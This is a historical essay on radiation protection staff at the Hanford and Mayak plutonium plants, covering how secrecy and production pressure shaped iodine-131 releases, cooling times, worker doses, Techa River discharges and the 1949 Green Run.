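# Safety officials inside secret nuclear weapons programs under production pressure

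## The secret programs, their safety staff and the measures of radiation

The United States began making plutonium for nuclear weapons in 1944 and the Soviet Union in 1948, both in secret and on an industrial scale. Both countries also hired people to protect workers and, to some extent, people living nearby from radiation. They included physicians, physicists, and technicians who carried instruments around the plants. The Americans called the new specialists health physicists, and the Soviet plants employed dosimetrists. Here, "safety official" means anyone inside such a program whose job includes measuring, limiting or reporting a hazard. Their superiors were responsible for producing plutonium, testing weapons and, later, generating electricity.

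Plutonium production starts in a reactor, where neutrons turn a little of the uranium in metal slugs into plutonium. A separation plant then dissolves the slugs in acid and extracts the plutonium, leaving behind other materials that include fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms. Workers are exposed to radiation at the reactor face, near the dissolving tanks and wherever a pipe leaks, and people outside the fence are exposed through material released from the stack or into the river.

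### Who the American safety staff worked for

During the war the program belonged to the Army. General Leslie Groves commanded the Manhattan Project, formally the Manhattan District of the Corps of Engineers, and companies built and ran the plants under contract. Du Pont ran Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, until General Electric took over in 1946. In 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over from the Army, and the contractors stayed. Until 1975 the AEC was responsible both for making weapons and for regulating nuclear safety.

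Radiation protection began in 1942, when physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory started to worry about their own life expectancy and their director, Arthur Compton, set up a health division under the radiologist Robert Stone. In the spring of 1943 Groves placed a military Medical Section above the division and chose another radiologist, Stafford Warren, to lead the section.

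Accounts differ on Groves's motive for the appointment. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014), drawing on Barton Hacker's history of the period, reports that Groves had lost patience with research into hazards because it threatened to slow the bomb, and that he wanted medical officers who would be subservient to him. The Manhattan District's official history of the medical program (1946) gives an administrative reason, that the District was taking over research contracts from another agency and needed a physician on the District Engineer's staff. Colonel James Marshall, in a recollection the museum relates elsewhere, pointed to the women who had died after painting watch dials with radium. All three may be true. Whatever Groves's motive, the program's senior safety official now owed his post to Groves, who was also responsible for the program's schedule.

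The Manhattan District's stated objective for its medical program was to "facilitate the progress of the Project by safeguarding the health of the employees", which made health a means to production. The two aims probably agreed most of the time, since sick workers produce little, but when they conflicted, a safety official could not cite this wording to justify putting health first.

At Hanford the physician in charge, W. D. Norwood, answered to Du Pont's assistant plant manager. The radiation monitors formed the Health Instruments division, at first a branch of the company's medical department. An in-house history, *Achievements in HAPO Radiation Monitoring, 1944 to 1954*, records that Health Instruments became a separate department in February 1948 under Herbert Parker, an English medical physicist who had come to Hanford in 1944. In September 1951 management split the monitoring work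 into four groups and put three of them, including those for the reactors and the separation plants, inside the Manufacturing Department. The aim was to speed up monitoring and to help operators and monitors understand each other, but it also meant that monitors in those three groups worked for the same department whose jobs they might need to hold up.

Du Pont and then General Electric hired and paid the monitors, and presumably could dismiss them too. The AEC could put pressure on its contractor, but it did not employ the monitors. By contrast, the Army commissioned many of Warren's physicians, mainly for security and partly to keep capable doctors on the job.

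### Who the Soviet safety staff worked for

In August 1945 the Soviet government put its bomb project under a committee headed by Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief, and created an atomic directorate to build and run the plants. In 1953 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name concealed its nuclear work, replaced the directorate. Efim Slavsky ran the ministry from 1957 until after the Chernobyl accident.

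The first Soviet plutonium works was Mayak, in the southern Urals. *The Formation of the Atomic Industry in the Urals* (Bochkareva, 2020) recounts that dosimetry and medical services began to form there in 1947 and 1948. The dosimetrists could see the work, but they seem to have answered to the plant's management. The Ministry of Public Health was in charge of radiation safety and medical supervision, and one of its deputy ministers, Avetik Burnazyan, headed special departments for the purpose. Because he was not responsible for producing plutonium, the medical staff had some independence on paper, but secrecy rules kept them out of the work rooms of Mayak's main plants until the end of 1952.

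It is less clear who could dismiss a dosimetrist at Mayak than who could dismiss a monitor at Hanford. The working notes published as *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) show the arrangement at the top of the Soviet system more plainly. On 3 July 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev asked Slavsky's first deputy, A. G. Meshkov, what he was responsible for. Meshkov replied that he oversaw a couple of main departments and was also in charge of safety procedures overall. The state nuclear regulator, then three years old, had grown out of a unit of Slavsky's ministry.

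### Production pressure

Production pressure is the push to meet an output or schedule target when a safety measure would slow production. A quota creates this pressure only when someone has to choose between meeting it and taking the safety measure.

The clearest example of pay tied to output comes from Chernobyl. It was a civilian power station under the Ministry of Energy and Electrification, but designers in the weapons program had developed its graphite-moderated, water-cooled RBMK reactors. Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government commission on the accident, told the CPSU Politburo that the station's director drew double salary for meeting the electricity quota. Gorbachev asked whether other employees' pay also depended on output, and Shcherbina said yes. This answer helped his case, because the commission laid the main blame on the station and the energy ministry. However, the published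 notes record no objection to it, although the former director, Viktor Bryukhanov, spoke later in the same session. The pay rule gave employees a motive to put output first, but it does not show that anyone on shift skipped a precaution for money.

In the summer of 1948, soon after the second start of Mayak's first reactor, another accident called for a shutdown and repairs. According to Bochkareva, the project's leaders chose to repair the reactor while it ran, in breach of radiation safety requirements, because a shutdown could have put the first bomb behind schedule. Plant managers also removed changing rooms and decontamination checkpoints from the building plans against scientists' advice, citing pressure from above. Workers wore their own clothes on the job and ate in a canteen inside one of the production buildings.

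Hanford's nearest counterpart to a quota was reactor power, since a reactor makes plutonium roughly in proportion to its power. The three wartime reactors were each designed for 250 megawatts and were running at about that level in July 1945. By January 1951, according to *Achievements in HAPO Radiation Monitoring, 1944 to 1954*, General Electric was running them at 320, 330 and 345 megawatts. Fuel slugs ruptured more often, and each rupture required repairs in a strong radiation field. Between 1946 and 1954, the dose rates that maintenance crews encountered rose by a factor of 100 to 1000. The history attributes this to the higher power levels, but power in these reactors had risen less than 50% by the start of 1951, so the ruptures and the slow build-up of radioactivity in old parts presumably explain much of the increase.

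The monitors surveyed the reactors as the power increased, to check that staff exposure did not increase with it. According to this account, others made the decision to raise the power. The account is a staff history with "achievements" in its title, so it is unlikely to include the arguments the monitors lost.

### Classification and compartmentation

Classifying a document gives it a grade of secrecy that limits who may read it. Compartmentation goes further by giving each person, however trusted, only the secret information that his or her own task requires. This limits the damage a spy can do, because a spy in one workshop learns only about that workshop. It can also keep safety information from people at risk. A security officer can decide in good faith that the fitter who repairs the pipes does not need the physicist's calculation of what the process gives off. A farmer downwind, who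 has no task in the program, would receive no secret information under this rule.

The Manhattan District openly acknowledged that secrecy hindered its own doctors. It kept the exchange of information between related projects to a minimum, found it hard to stop laboratories from duplicating each other's work, and took great care that medical findings reached only the people entitled to them. At Hanford, secrecy greatly complicated the training of staff in radiation hazards, and many of the forms on which monitors recorded their readings were classified at first. According to the National Park Service's *Health Physics*, the name of the new profession disguised its purpose.

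Soviet practice was harsher. Kate Brown, a historian of Mayak, writes that security officials made workers memorize complicated blueprints and procedures but kept them ignorant of how harmful the materials were. Bochkareva writes that the layout of equipment was also secret, so people could not find their bearings in an emergency, and that the secrecy led to overexposure even among the plants' scientific heads. Readings from the film badges that recorded each worker's dose stayed secret until about 1954.

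Safety data can also reveal secrets, because a plant's discharges depend partly on how much it makes, and a foreign analyst can use them to estimate production. *What We Now Know*, a chapter in the final report of the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), describes a case from 1954, when Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to public fishing. Officials worried that figures on the contamination would let an outsider estimate plutonium output. Parker and others also worried about public relations, and for many years Hanford published neither figures nor a warning. The security argument had merit, but it is difficult to tell from the outside how much of the silence it explains. The same doubt applied to Hanford's environmental records for decades. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Environmental Studies*,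 the reporter Karen Dorn Steele recalls the government arguing in court that monitoring reports might give away the secret of the bomb. The government released the reports in 1986.

In 1946, officials at Hanford wanted to know whether radioactive iodine was collecting in nearby farm animals. The biologist Karl Herde recalled years later, in a letter that ACHRE quotes, how he took the measurements in secret. Two security agents drove him to farms along the Yakima River and introduced him as Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture, there to try out an instrument for testing the vigour of livestock. He held the probe over each animal's thyroid while the owner was looking at something else, so the farmers did not know he was measuring radiation.

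### Activity, dose and half-life

Activity is the rate at which the atoms in a sample decay. Most of the documents use the older unit, the curie, which is 37 billion decays a second. Dose measures the radiation a body absorbs. A rad is a hundredth of a joule of radiation energy absorbed by each kilogram of tissue. A rem is a rad adjusted for the kind of radiation, since alpha particles do more damage than gamma rays for the same energy. For gamma rays, one rad is about one rem. In modern units, 100 rad is 1 gray and 100 rem is 1 sievert.

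Activity alone does not determine dose. A thousand curies in a shielded tank may harm nobody, while a millionth of a curie of iodine-131 in a small child's thyroid gives that gland some tens of rad. Calculating a person's dose from the curies in a stack requires knowledge of the wind, rain, pasture and diet, and much of the later dispute over harm concerns this calculation.

The half-life, T, of a radioactive substance is the time in which half of its atoms decay. The fraction left after t days is

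(1/2)^(t/T)

with T also in days. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days. After 40 days, which is five half-lives, 1/32 of it remains, or about 3 percent.

Many arguments about schedules concern cooling time, which is how long used fuel sits before a plant dissolves it. Every extra eight days of cooling halves the iodine that can escape but also delays the plutonium. According to a US Defense Threat Reduction Agency account of the Soviet program, pressure to catch up with the United States shortened the cooling period, which raised workers' dose rates.

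A few reference points help in reading the doses. Those for acute sickness are approximate and assume exposure of the whole body.

| Dose | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 rem in a year | Natural background in most places |
| 5 rem in a year | Present US limit for a radiation worker |
| 30 rem in a year | Limit for Mayak staff in 1949, as Bochkareva gives it |
| About 100 rem within hours | Acute radiation sickness: nausea, then falling blood counts |
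| About 400 rem within hours | Death of roughly half the people exposed, without treatment |

The effect of a radiation dose depends as much on how long the exposure lasts as on the total. A hundred rem spread over twenty years causes no acute sickness, but it raises the risk of cancer.

### The duties of the post

A safety official's duties roughly follow the course of the work. The official sets limits on exposure and releases, and holds production to them. When managers plan a specific dangerous operation, the official advises them on whether and how to go ahead. The official also works to prevent accidents and reports those that happen. When people have been exposed, the official must decide what to tell them and estimate the harm to them, though the employer may dislike the answer. If a machine has a defect, the official must persuade its designers to correct it, and after an accident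 must find the cause, often with data that the designers hold. Finally, the official must stop unsafe work, which requires the authority to do so without the consent of the people running it.

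## Setting limits and holding production to them: Hanford and Mayak

A radiation limit protects people only if someone changes how the plant runs when a reading exceeds it. Hanford and Mayak both had limits and staff who took readings. At Hanford, releases of iodine-131 to the air peaked in October 1945 and had fallen about a thousandfold by 1949. At Mayak, which began operating in 1948, the average worker's yearly dose stayed close to the official limit for about five years. The comparison is rough because the best Hanford records cover releases beyond the site, while the best Mayak records cover workers at the plant. But both plants made plutonium, and at both, one way to get it sooner was to expose people to more radiation.

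### How iodine left the Hanford stacks

Iodine-131 builds up in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, but it also decays, so the amount levels off after about seven weeks. Heeb (1993), in *Iodine-131 Releases From the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947*, put that level at about 24,200 curies for every megawatt of reactor power. Hanford's first reactors ran at roughly one megawatt for each ton of uranium. M tons of fuel that had spent t days out of the reactor therefore held about

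24,200 × M × (1/2)^(t/8.04)

curies of iodine-131, where 8.04 days is the half-life.

The separation plants usually dissolved fuel in charges of 3.3 tons, or 840 slugs. Operators stripped off the aluminum cladding with caustic soda, then added nitric acid, which dissolved the uranium about 1.1 tons at a time. Iodine bubbled out as a gas, and a steam jet drew it towards a stack 200 feet high. By the formula, a charge fresh from the reactor held about 80,000 curies of iodine. About 3,300 curies remained after 37 days, and about 14 after 100 days. Roughly nine-tenths of the remaining iodine escaped up the stack.

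Hanford's health physicists recognized early that iodine was the most pressing hazard. Most other fission products stayed in the solution, which operators could store and deal with later. The other radioactive gases were chemically inert and soon dispersed. According to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*, iodine-131 accounts for over 90 percent of the radiation dose that people ever received from Hanford.

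Heeb estimated the total release as part of a dose reconstruction, a later calculation of the doses people received. He used daily power logs, plutonium accounts and a logbook kept by the Health Instruments staff to trace the fuel from reactor to dissolver. He then ran the calculation a hundred times, varying whatever the records left uncertain. The average release for 1944 to 1947 was 685,000 curies, with a standard deviation of about 5 percent.

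The same project had earlier estimated 406,000 curies. Part of the difference is that the fuel had cooled for about two days less, on average, than the earlier source indicated, which is enough to leave 20 percent more iodine.

### Weather, cooling time and scrubbers

The simplest control was to choose when to dissolve fuel. On a still, clear night, the air near the ground is often colder than the air above it, and gas from a tall stack tends to stay high as it drifts away. On a sunny day, rising and sinking air can bring the gas down close to the plant. Hanford's rules were meant to keep air carrying iodine from reaching the ground nearby. From June 1945 they banned dissolving fuel during the day shift, presumably for this reason.

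The ban removed one shift in three. Dissolving 1.1 tons took about eight hours and a plant could do only one batch at a time, so the two separation plants together could still handle about 130 tons a month. In June 1945 they dissolved only 34 tons, according to monthly totals that Heeb reprints, so the ban probably did not reduce plutonium output. By October they were dissolving 118 tons a month. If the ban still applied then, it was close to limiting production.

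Waiting for good weather leaves the amount of iodine released unchanged and spreads it over a wider area. This lowers the highest doses but gives a small dose to people who would otherwise have received none.

Cooling time was a much more effective control. The figures below come from Heeb's reconstruction and are for T Plant, the first of the two separation plants.

| Month | Average cooling time (days) | Fuel dissolved (tons) | Iodine-131 released (curies) |
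|---|---|---|---|
| February 1945 | 53 | 7 | 2,100 |
| June 1945 | 37 | 16 | 22,000 |
| October 1945 | 40 | 54 | 45,000 |
| January 1946 | 73 | 33 | 2,100 |
| December 1947 | 100 | 26 | 180 |

Between February and June 1945 the average cooling time fell by 16 days, which is two half-lives, so each ton of fuel released about four times as much iodine. The cooling time fell under production pressure, as the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos was waiting for the plutonium for its first test, held in July.

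The National Academies' *Objectives and Goals of HEDR* reports that urgency led the plants to process fuel after only a few days of cooling. Heeb's batch-by-batch figures are more convincing, and they put the shortest cooling times at about 30 days.

From October 1945 to December 1947, T Plant's release fell by a factor of about 250. Longer cooling clearly accounted for most of the drop. It alone would have cut the release by a factor of about 165, and the plant was also dissolving half as much fuel. Together, these two changes would give a somewhat larger drop than the actual one, probably because the calculation uses a monthly average and some batches cooled for less time.

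Longer cooling delays plutonium production without reducing the total amount. Once the storage pools hold the extra fuel, the plant can dissolve as much each month as it did before. At the end of 1947 the two plants were dissolving about 56 tons a month, so 60 more days of cooling kept roughly 110 extra tons in storage. Fuel of that period probably yielded a little under 200 grams of plutonium per ton. By that rough estimate, the longer cooling delayed about 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

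In the summer of 1945, a two-month delay would have put off both the first test and the bombing of Nagasaki. In 1947 such a delay was easier to accept, though the American stockpile was still small.

From 1948, Hanford also used scrubbers to clean the gas before releasing it from the stack, which removed an estimated 90 percent of the iodine. That tenfold cut equals about 3.3 half-lives, so scrubbers reduced the iodine as much as some 27 days of cooling would have, without delaying any plutonium. They required money and construction, which were probably the easiest demands for a production manager to accept.

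### Who brought the releases down

Hanford's monthly emissions peaked after the war, in October 1945, when the two plants released about 92,000 curies of iodine, or some 3,000 curies a day. ACHRE's final report nevertheless compares the low emissions of 1949 with Hanford's "wartime highs". By Heeb's monthly figures, about 60 percent of the four-year total was released after August 1945, when Japan had already announced its surrender. Some of that iodine came from fuel irradiated during the war, but there was no chemical reason to dissolve it so soon.

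The releases then dropped quickly, to about 380 curies a day by January 1946, when the Army was still in charge of the program and Du Pont was still running Hanford. They were about 200 curies a day when the AEC took over in January 1947, and about 8 by that December. A thousandfold cut from the peak would mean about 3 curies a day in 1949. Most of the reduction therefore came before the scrubbers and before any outside body devoted to stack gases had met.

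People at Hanford therefore deserve much of the credit, although it is easier to establish when cooling times grew longer than who ordered the change. Herbert Parker's Health Instruments staff are the most obvious candidates to have argued for it. Parker worked in Seattle before joining the Metallurgical Laboratory in 1942. According to the National Park Service, he was the principal organizer of radiation protection at the Oak Ridge laboratory in 1943 and one of the first three people to hold the title of health physicist. He arrived at Hanford with a clearer idea of what radiation protection involved than almost anyone else had.

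His staff could also argue from measurements. They drew air from the stack at the 50-foot level, bubbled it through a sodium carbonate solution that absorbed the iodine, and measured the solution's radioactivity, typically every 15 minutes while the fuel dissolved. But iodine stuck to the inside of the sampling pipe, which would have made readings too low, and contamination in the sampling building made the background hard to control. As the staff gained experience, they revised their estimates of the fraction of iodine that escaped, generally upward. They probably underestimated the releases during the months when releases were highest.

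Parker's staff could recommend longer cooling, but the plants' managers had a plutonium schedule to meet. The end of the war relaxed the schedule, which may explain the first large drop better than the staff's arguments do.

The AEC then officially backed the case for safety. Until 1947 the plants had run largely on their own authority. The new agency promptly set up an advisory panel to review their safety practices, and the panel concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." During 1947, average cooling time at T Plant rose from 66 days to 100. The review may have contributed, or Hanford may have been continuing what it had begun in 1945. Either way, defenders of short cooling times could no longer rely on their most natural argument, that the plants had always run that way.

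The Stack Gas Working Group, which the AEC set up to study air pollution from its production plants, first met in mid-1948. ACHRE quotes the group's chair as reporting that the AEC wanted radioactive material removed from the gas "insofar as is humanly and economically feasible." Because estimates of the risk were so uncertain, the chair added, "no limit short of zero should be considered satisfactory for the present."

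No plant could meet a limit of zero, and the phrase about economic feasibility let managers object to the cost of any particular measure. But with a target of zero, a manager has to explain why the next reduction is not worth making, rather than stopping once the plant is below a numerical limit.

The Air Force unintentionally provided an independent check on the result. In late 1948 and early 1949 it flew instruments near Oak Ridge and Hanford to learn whether aircraft could detect gases from nuclear plants. The instruments picked up Oak Ridge's releases as far as 15 miles away but detected nothing beyond two miles at Hanford, because the plant had cut its emissions so much. The Air Force had hoped for a detectable plume, so it had no reason to understate Hanford's emissions. The short detection range there led to the Green Run of December 1949, when Hanford set aside its normal controls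 for an intelligence experiment.

### Measuring in secret

*Legend and legacy*, a history of Hanford's fifty years of defense production, calls the site's early environmental monitoring records the most complete in the world for that period. Du Pont deserves some of the credit. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Crawford Greenewalt, a senior Du Pont engineer on the project, had staff monitor air, water, plants and animals around the works. Ruth Patrick, the biologist who influenced him, recalled that he never refused her a study because of its cost. She was speaking warmly of an old ally, and about Du Pont's plants in general, but her account suggests that at least one powerful person on the production side wanted the measurements.

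Hanford's staff had been sampling air, soil, water and vegetation for several years before Karl Herde, posing as an agriculture official, scanned farm animals along the Yakima River in 1946. In his letter, Herde wrote that the group considered farm animals a much more sensitive subject than soil or plants, because news of iodine across the region would have had "a tremendous public relations impact". Other radioactive materials in the animals might also have had some significance for national defense. He was instructed to concentrate on the high readings. Every farmer he and his escorts approached that day cooperated.

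The survey was a sensible way to measure contamination. Thyroids concentrate iodine, so a reading over an animal's throat can detect contamination that an air sample would miss. But the deception kept farmers from acting on the results. Had Hanford told them about the iodine, they could have kept their cows off fresh pasture and fed them stored hay until most of the iodine had decayed. This would not have reduced plutonium production.

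Nobody at Hanford yet understood how important milk was as a source of exposure. Cows that graze on contaminated pasture pass iodine into their milk, and the *HTDS Guide*, written by the CDC for a study of thyroid disease near Hanford, identifies milk as the main route by which most people received it. In 1949 the staff's limit for iodine on vegetation was meant to prevent injury to livestock. It was still strict, since Washington State's threshold for acting to protect people's food was not much higher when ACHRE reported in the 1990s. The limit was roughly right for a hazard the staff had not identified, but the plant had greatly exceeded it on a few occasions, and people living nearby had no way of knowing.

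Secrecy extended to the controls. In 1948 the AEC prepared a pamphlet on how it handled radioactive waste. The Defense Department objected that any description of how Hanford reduced contamination could help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. The failed flights showed that this concern was reasonable. In October 1949 the AEC decided to publish the pamphlet anyway, without specific numbers, to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria." Readers could learn that Hanford took care, but not how much iodine it had released before it did so. The government did not acknowledge that the releases could have harmed people's health until July 1990, when Energy Secretary James Watkins did so, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

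### The doses of Mayak's workers

Far less information is available on how Mayak's managers weighed iodine against output, but the workers' doses are well documented. Researchers from Russia and the United States have estimated doses for each member of a cohort, a fixed group whose health they follow over time. The cohort includes 22,377 people who started work in Mayak's main plants between 1948 and 1982, a quarter of them women.

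*Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers*, a study of skin cancer at Mayak, gives a mean gamma dose of 0.3 sievert (30 rem) for 1951, equal to the yearly limit that Bochkareva reports for 1949. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, a study of the closed city where the workers lived, reports mean yearly doses of around 200 milligray (about 20 rem) or more until 1953.

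If the 1949 limit still applied in 1951, the average worker's dose was exactly at the limit. Either many workers exceeded it or a smaller number exceeded it by a wide margin, and probably both. The highest dose any man in the cohort received in one year was 2.48 sievert, about eight times the limit. By the end of their careers, 17 percent of the workers had accumulated more than 1 sievert. A limit that the average worker reaches is not controlling exposure, though it may still help a doctor decide whom to worry about first.

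*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, a paper on the statistics of the Mayak doses, notes that workers at Mayak received a substantially larger average external dose than workers at Hanford. The Mayak average was also larger than the average among the Japanese atomic bomb survivors whom researchers have followed since the war. The survivors received their doses almost at once, while the Mayak workers received theirs over years, so the two averages do not imply the same injuries.

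Even these figures leave out inhaled plutonium dust, because film badges register gamma rays and the alpha particles from plutonium in the lungs cannot reach them. Workers inhaled the most plutonium between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators. Gamma doses, which were easy to measure, had begun to fall well before 1958. About three-quarters of the cohort were exposed to both plutonium inside the body and external radiation.

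More than half of the workers joined between 1948 and 1958, when conditions were worst, according to *Risk of stomach cancer incidence in a cohort of Mayak PA workers*. Almost 79 percent started before they were 30, which left many years in which a cancer could develop, and 59 percent worked at Mayak for more than ten years.

The most direct evidence of harm is acute radiation sickness. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* counts 43 workers who developed it after sudden large doses of gamma rays and neutrons. Deaths years later are much harder to attribute. *Dose rate effect on mortality from ischemic heart disease* records 3,824 deaths from circulatory disease among the 13,156 workers in the cohort whom researchers classed as residents. Circulatory disease is a common cause of death everywhere, so the total alone is little evidence of an effect from radiation. To find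 an effect on deaths from circulatory disease or cancer, researchers have to compare death rates among workers with different doses while allowing for age, smoking and other causes. *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* covers cancers outside the lung, liver and bone, the three organs where inhaled plutonium does most of its damage.

### What Mayak's doctors could do

Mayak's physicians monitored the workers' health from the plant's early years, following a protocol written for the purpose, according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers*, a study of liver and bile duct cancer. Their records went into a medical database called "Clinic" that researchers still rely on.

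Two of these physicians, Angelina Guskova and Grigory Baysogolov, became the leading Soviet authorities on chronic radiation sickness, an illness that develops over months or years of high exposure. Its main signs include falling blood counts. The main treatment was to move the patient to a job with less radiation, preferably before the bone marrow suffered lasting damage. Doctors could use blood tests to identify who needed to move, but it is much less certain whether they could order the move or only ask a plant manager for it.

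With the average dose at the limit, moving everyone who exceeded it would have taken many trained people out of the most important workshops at once. Managers would have needed replacements who already had security clearance and some training, and the replacements would soon have reached the limit themselves. A doctor could probably get individual workers moved out if they were visibly ill or close to it. Enforcing the limit for everybody would have meant slowing the plant or rebuilding parts of it, and no physician had the authority to do that.

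Until the end of 1952, the doctors also had to work without seeing the rooms where their patients received their doses, so they could detect a falling blood count but could not trace it to a leaking valve or a badly placed control panel.

Admitting the doctors to the work rooms may well have helped lower doses after 1953, and the dates fit reasonably well, but we cannot isolate their effect from the dose data alone. The mean dose was already falling from its 1951 level, and in 1953 Stalin died, Beria fell from power and a new ministry took over the plants. By then the Soviet Union also had working bombs, and its engineers had several years' experience of running the process.

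### The Techa River

From 1949, Mayak also discharged liquid waste into the Techa, a small river. Tens of thousands of people lived along it, and villagers downstream used it for drinking water, fishing and watering their animals. The commonly cited estimate is 76 million cubic meters of waste containing about 2.75 million curies, nearly all of it discharged by 1956.

Comparing this figure directly with Hanford's 685,000 curies of iodine-131 would be misleading, because almost all iodine-131 decays within three months, while the Techa waste included strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years and collects in bone. People on the Techa therefore kept receiving radiation long after the main discharges ended, from the riverbed, the flood plain and the strontium already in their bones.

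Hanford also discharged radioactivity into a river, in its reactors' used cooling water. The Columbia is far larger than the Techa and diluted the radioactivity far more, which was luck rather than the work of Hanford's safety officials. In the Hanford Environment Dose Reconstruction Project's *Source Term Subcommittee* report, the technical panel that supervised the project found that the river releases, even at their peak in the mid-1960s, contributed much less dose than the iodine released from 1944 to 1947.

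Discharges into the Techa were a harder problem for a safety official at Mayak than iodine was for Parker. Three months in a storage pool makes iodine-131 nearly harmless, but no practical delay does the same for strontium-90. The alternatives to discharging the waste were to build more tanks, concentrate the waste or dissolve less fuel. The first two required money and time, and the third would have reduced plutonium output. The volume of the discharges shows that production took priority, but it does not show whether anyone at Mayak argued for another course.

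Researchers are still working out the doses. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*, an overview of this research, lists talks on dose reconstruction for the Techa and on cancer among people who lived along it. Bruce Napier, whose earlier work helped establish that iodine-131 accounted for most of the dose at Hanford, spoke about the Techa and the residents of Mayak's closed city.

### Why Hanford's limits began to bind earlier

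Mayak's managers knew enough to protect people better than they did. The plant had a dose limit in 1949, and managers removed changing rooms from the building plans against scientists' advice. The statistical paper on Mayak's doses attributes the high exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials, which is partly right. The plant trained many young workers for a process that nobody in the Soviet Union had run before, and plutonium in the lungs was a new hazard everywhere.

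Hanford's record also makes it hard to explain the plant's limits on releases mainly by what its staff knew. The health physicists understood early that iodine was the main danger, yet Hanford released more than half a million curies of it in 1945. The plant then cut the releases by a factor of hundreds before anyone there understood the importance of milk. The staff knew which material to control, but something else must explain when they cut the releases.

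Urgency is the explanation that best fits the timing. Hanford shortened cooling times in the spring of 1945, when Los Alamos needed plutonium, and began to lengthen them that autumn, after the war. The United States then had no nuclear rival until August 1949. Hanford's period of greatest pressure lasted about a year. Mayak's began in 1948 with the race for a first Soviet bomb and continued afterwards, because the Soviet Union was still far behind the United States.

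The Americans had estimated the resulting cooling time at Mayak. For the Green Run, Hanford dissolved fuel after only 16 days to imitate the Soviet process, according to the National Park Service. The estimate may have been wrong, since nobody in the United States had seen Mayak. If it was right, fuel at Mayak went into the dissolvers with over a thousand times as much iodine-131 per ton as Hanford's did after 100 days, and it gave off much more radiation near the people handling it.

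The supply of labor probably mattered too. A manager short of skilled workers has a reason to protect them, but also a reason not to let a doctor take them off the job. Mayak's managers seem to have felt the second reason more strongly. A worker who moved house would still have been within their reach, because everyone lived in a closed city that existed to serve the plant. Hanford's workers could quit more easily, and General Electric had to persuade people to live and work in a desert.

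Hanford protected its workers better than its neighbors. From early on, it kept workers' doses well below Mayak's, while it released radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. The workers wore radiation badges, and the plant would have lost output if they fell ill. The medical program's stated purpose was to protect employees so that the project could progress, which left out the farmers. Mayak had the same reason to protect its workers, but the production pressure there was so strong that even people the plant needed received doses at the limit.

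Hanford had already made most of its cut in iodine releases by the time Health Instruments became a separate department, so the standing of the safety staff made less difference at the start than one might expect. Parker's staff did have advantages that the Mayak dosimetrists and doctors lacked, including access to the workplaces and, from 1947, an outside panel that officially declared the emergency over. The Soviet Ministry of Public Health might have served as a similar outside body, but its doctors could not enter the buildings. These advantages probably explain more about why Hanford kept cutting releases, from 8 curies a day towards zero, than about why it began.

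Hanford also kept its iodine controls when production became urgent again. The arms race sped up after 1949 and the AEC built more reactors, but cooling times still grew to about six months. By then the scrubbers were in place and the storage pools were full, so keeping the controls required little further sacrifice. Radioactive discharges to the Columbia River were harder to reduce. Hanford's original reactors and later ones of the same design took water from the river, passed it once through the core and returned it. The radioactivity they discharged grew as the plant expanded, until the mid-1960s, when eight of them were running at much higher power than the first three had. Any large reduction would probably have required a different cooling system or lower power, and lower power meant less plutonium.

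## Advising on a single dangerous operation: the Green Run of 1949

By 1949 Hanford was releasing only a few curies of iodine-131 on an ordinary day. On the night of 2 December that year it deliberately released about 8,000 curies. The operation became known as the Green Run because operators dissolved "green" fuel, which had cooled for only 16 days. It was an intelligence experiment for the Air Force, and Hanford's safety staff planned much of it. The experiment needed a release far larger than routine practice allowed, so the staff could not use their routine limits to decide whether to go ahead.

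### Why the Air Force wanted a larger plume

In 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower gave the Air Force the task of detecting Soviet nuclear tests from a distance. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the first Soviet bomb was unlikely before mid-1953, as the historian Gilbert Whittemore recounted at the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Public Meeting* (1994). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

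Jack Healy, a chemical engineer in Hanford's Health Instruments divisions, picked up some of the debris by accident. He had put an air filter on nearby Rattlesnake Mountain to study how contamination varied with height, and the samples decayed so fast that he suspected a bomb. In the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995), he recalled using the decay curves to date the explosion to within a few hours. He took the result to Herbert Parker. Air Force specialists arrived that night and had taken his samples and data by the next evening.

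The United States now wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Separation plants release radioactive gas, but Hanford's iodine controls had removed so much of it that aircraft on the earlier flights could not follow the plume far. On 25 October 1949, representatives of the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric met at Hanford and agreed to produce a stronger plume.

### How much iodine the plan added

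Hanford normally cooled its fuel for 90 to 100 days. With a half-life of 8.04 days, fuel cooled for 16 days contains more iodine-131 than fuel cooled for 90 days by a factor of

2^((90 − 16)/8.04) = 2^9.2 ≈ 590

The operators also left the scrubbers off, which increased the release by up to another factor of ten. Together these changes increased the release per ton of fuel roughly 5,900 times. If Hanford had processed the same fuel in the usual way, it would have released a little over one curie.

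The planners predicted a release of about 4,000 curies of iodine. In their report of May 1950, the staff put the release at about 7,800 curies, along with 20,000 curies of xenon, a less hazardous gas. They had planned to measure the iodine in the stack, but water collected in a sag in the sampling line and trapped the iodine. According to Whittemore, they later worked out the total from what they found on the ground. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet from the investigative arm of Congress, cites a 1992 recalculation of about 11,000 curies of iodine by Maurice Robkin, who worked on the Hanford dose reconstruction. ACHRE nevertheless used roughly 8,000 in 1995. The difference between the two estimates is unsurprising, since the stack sampler had failed.

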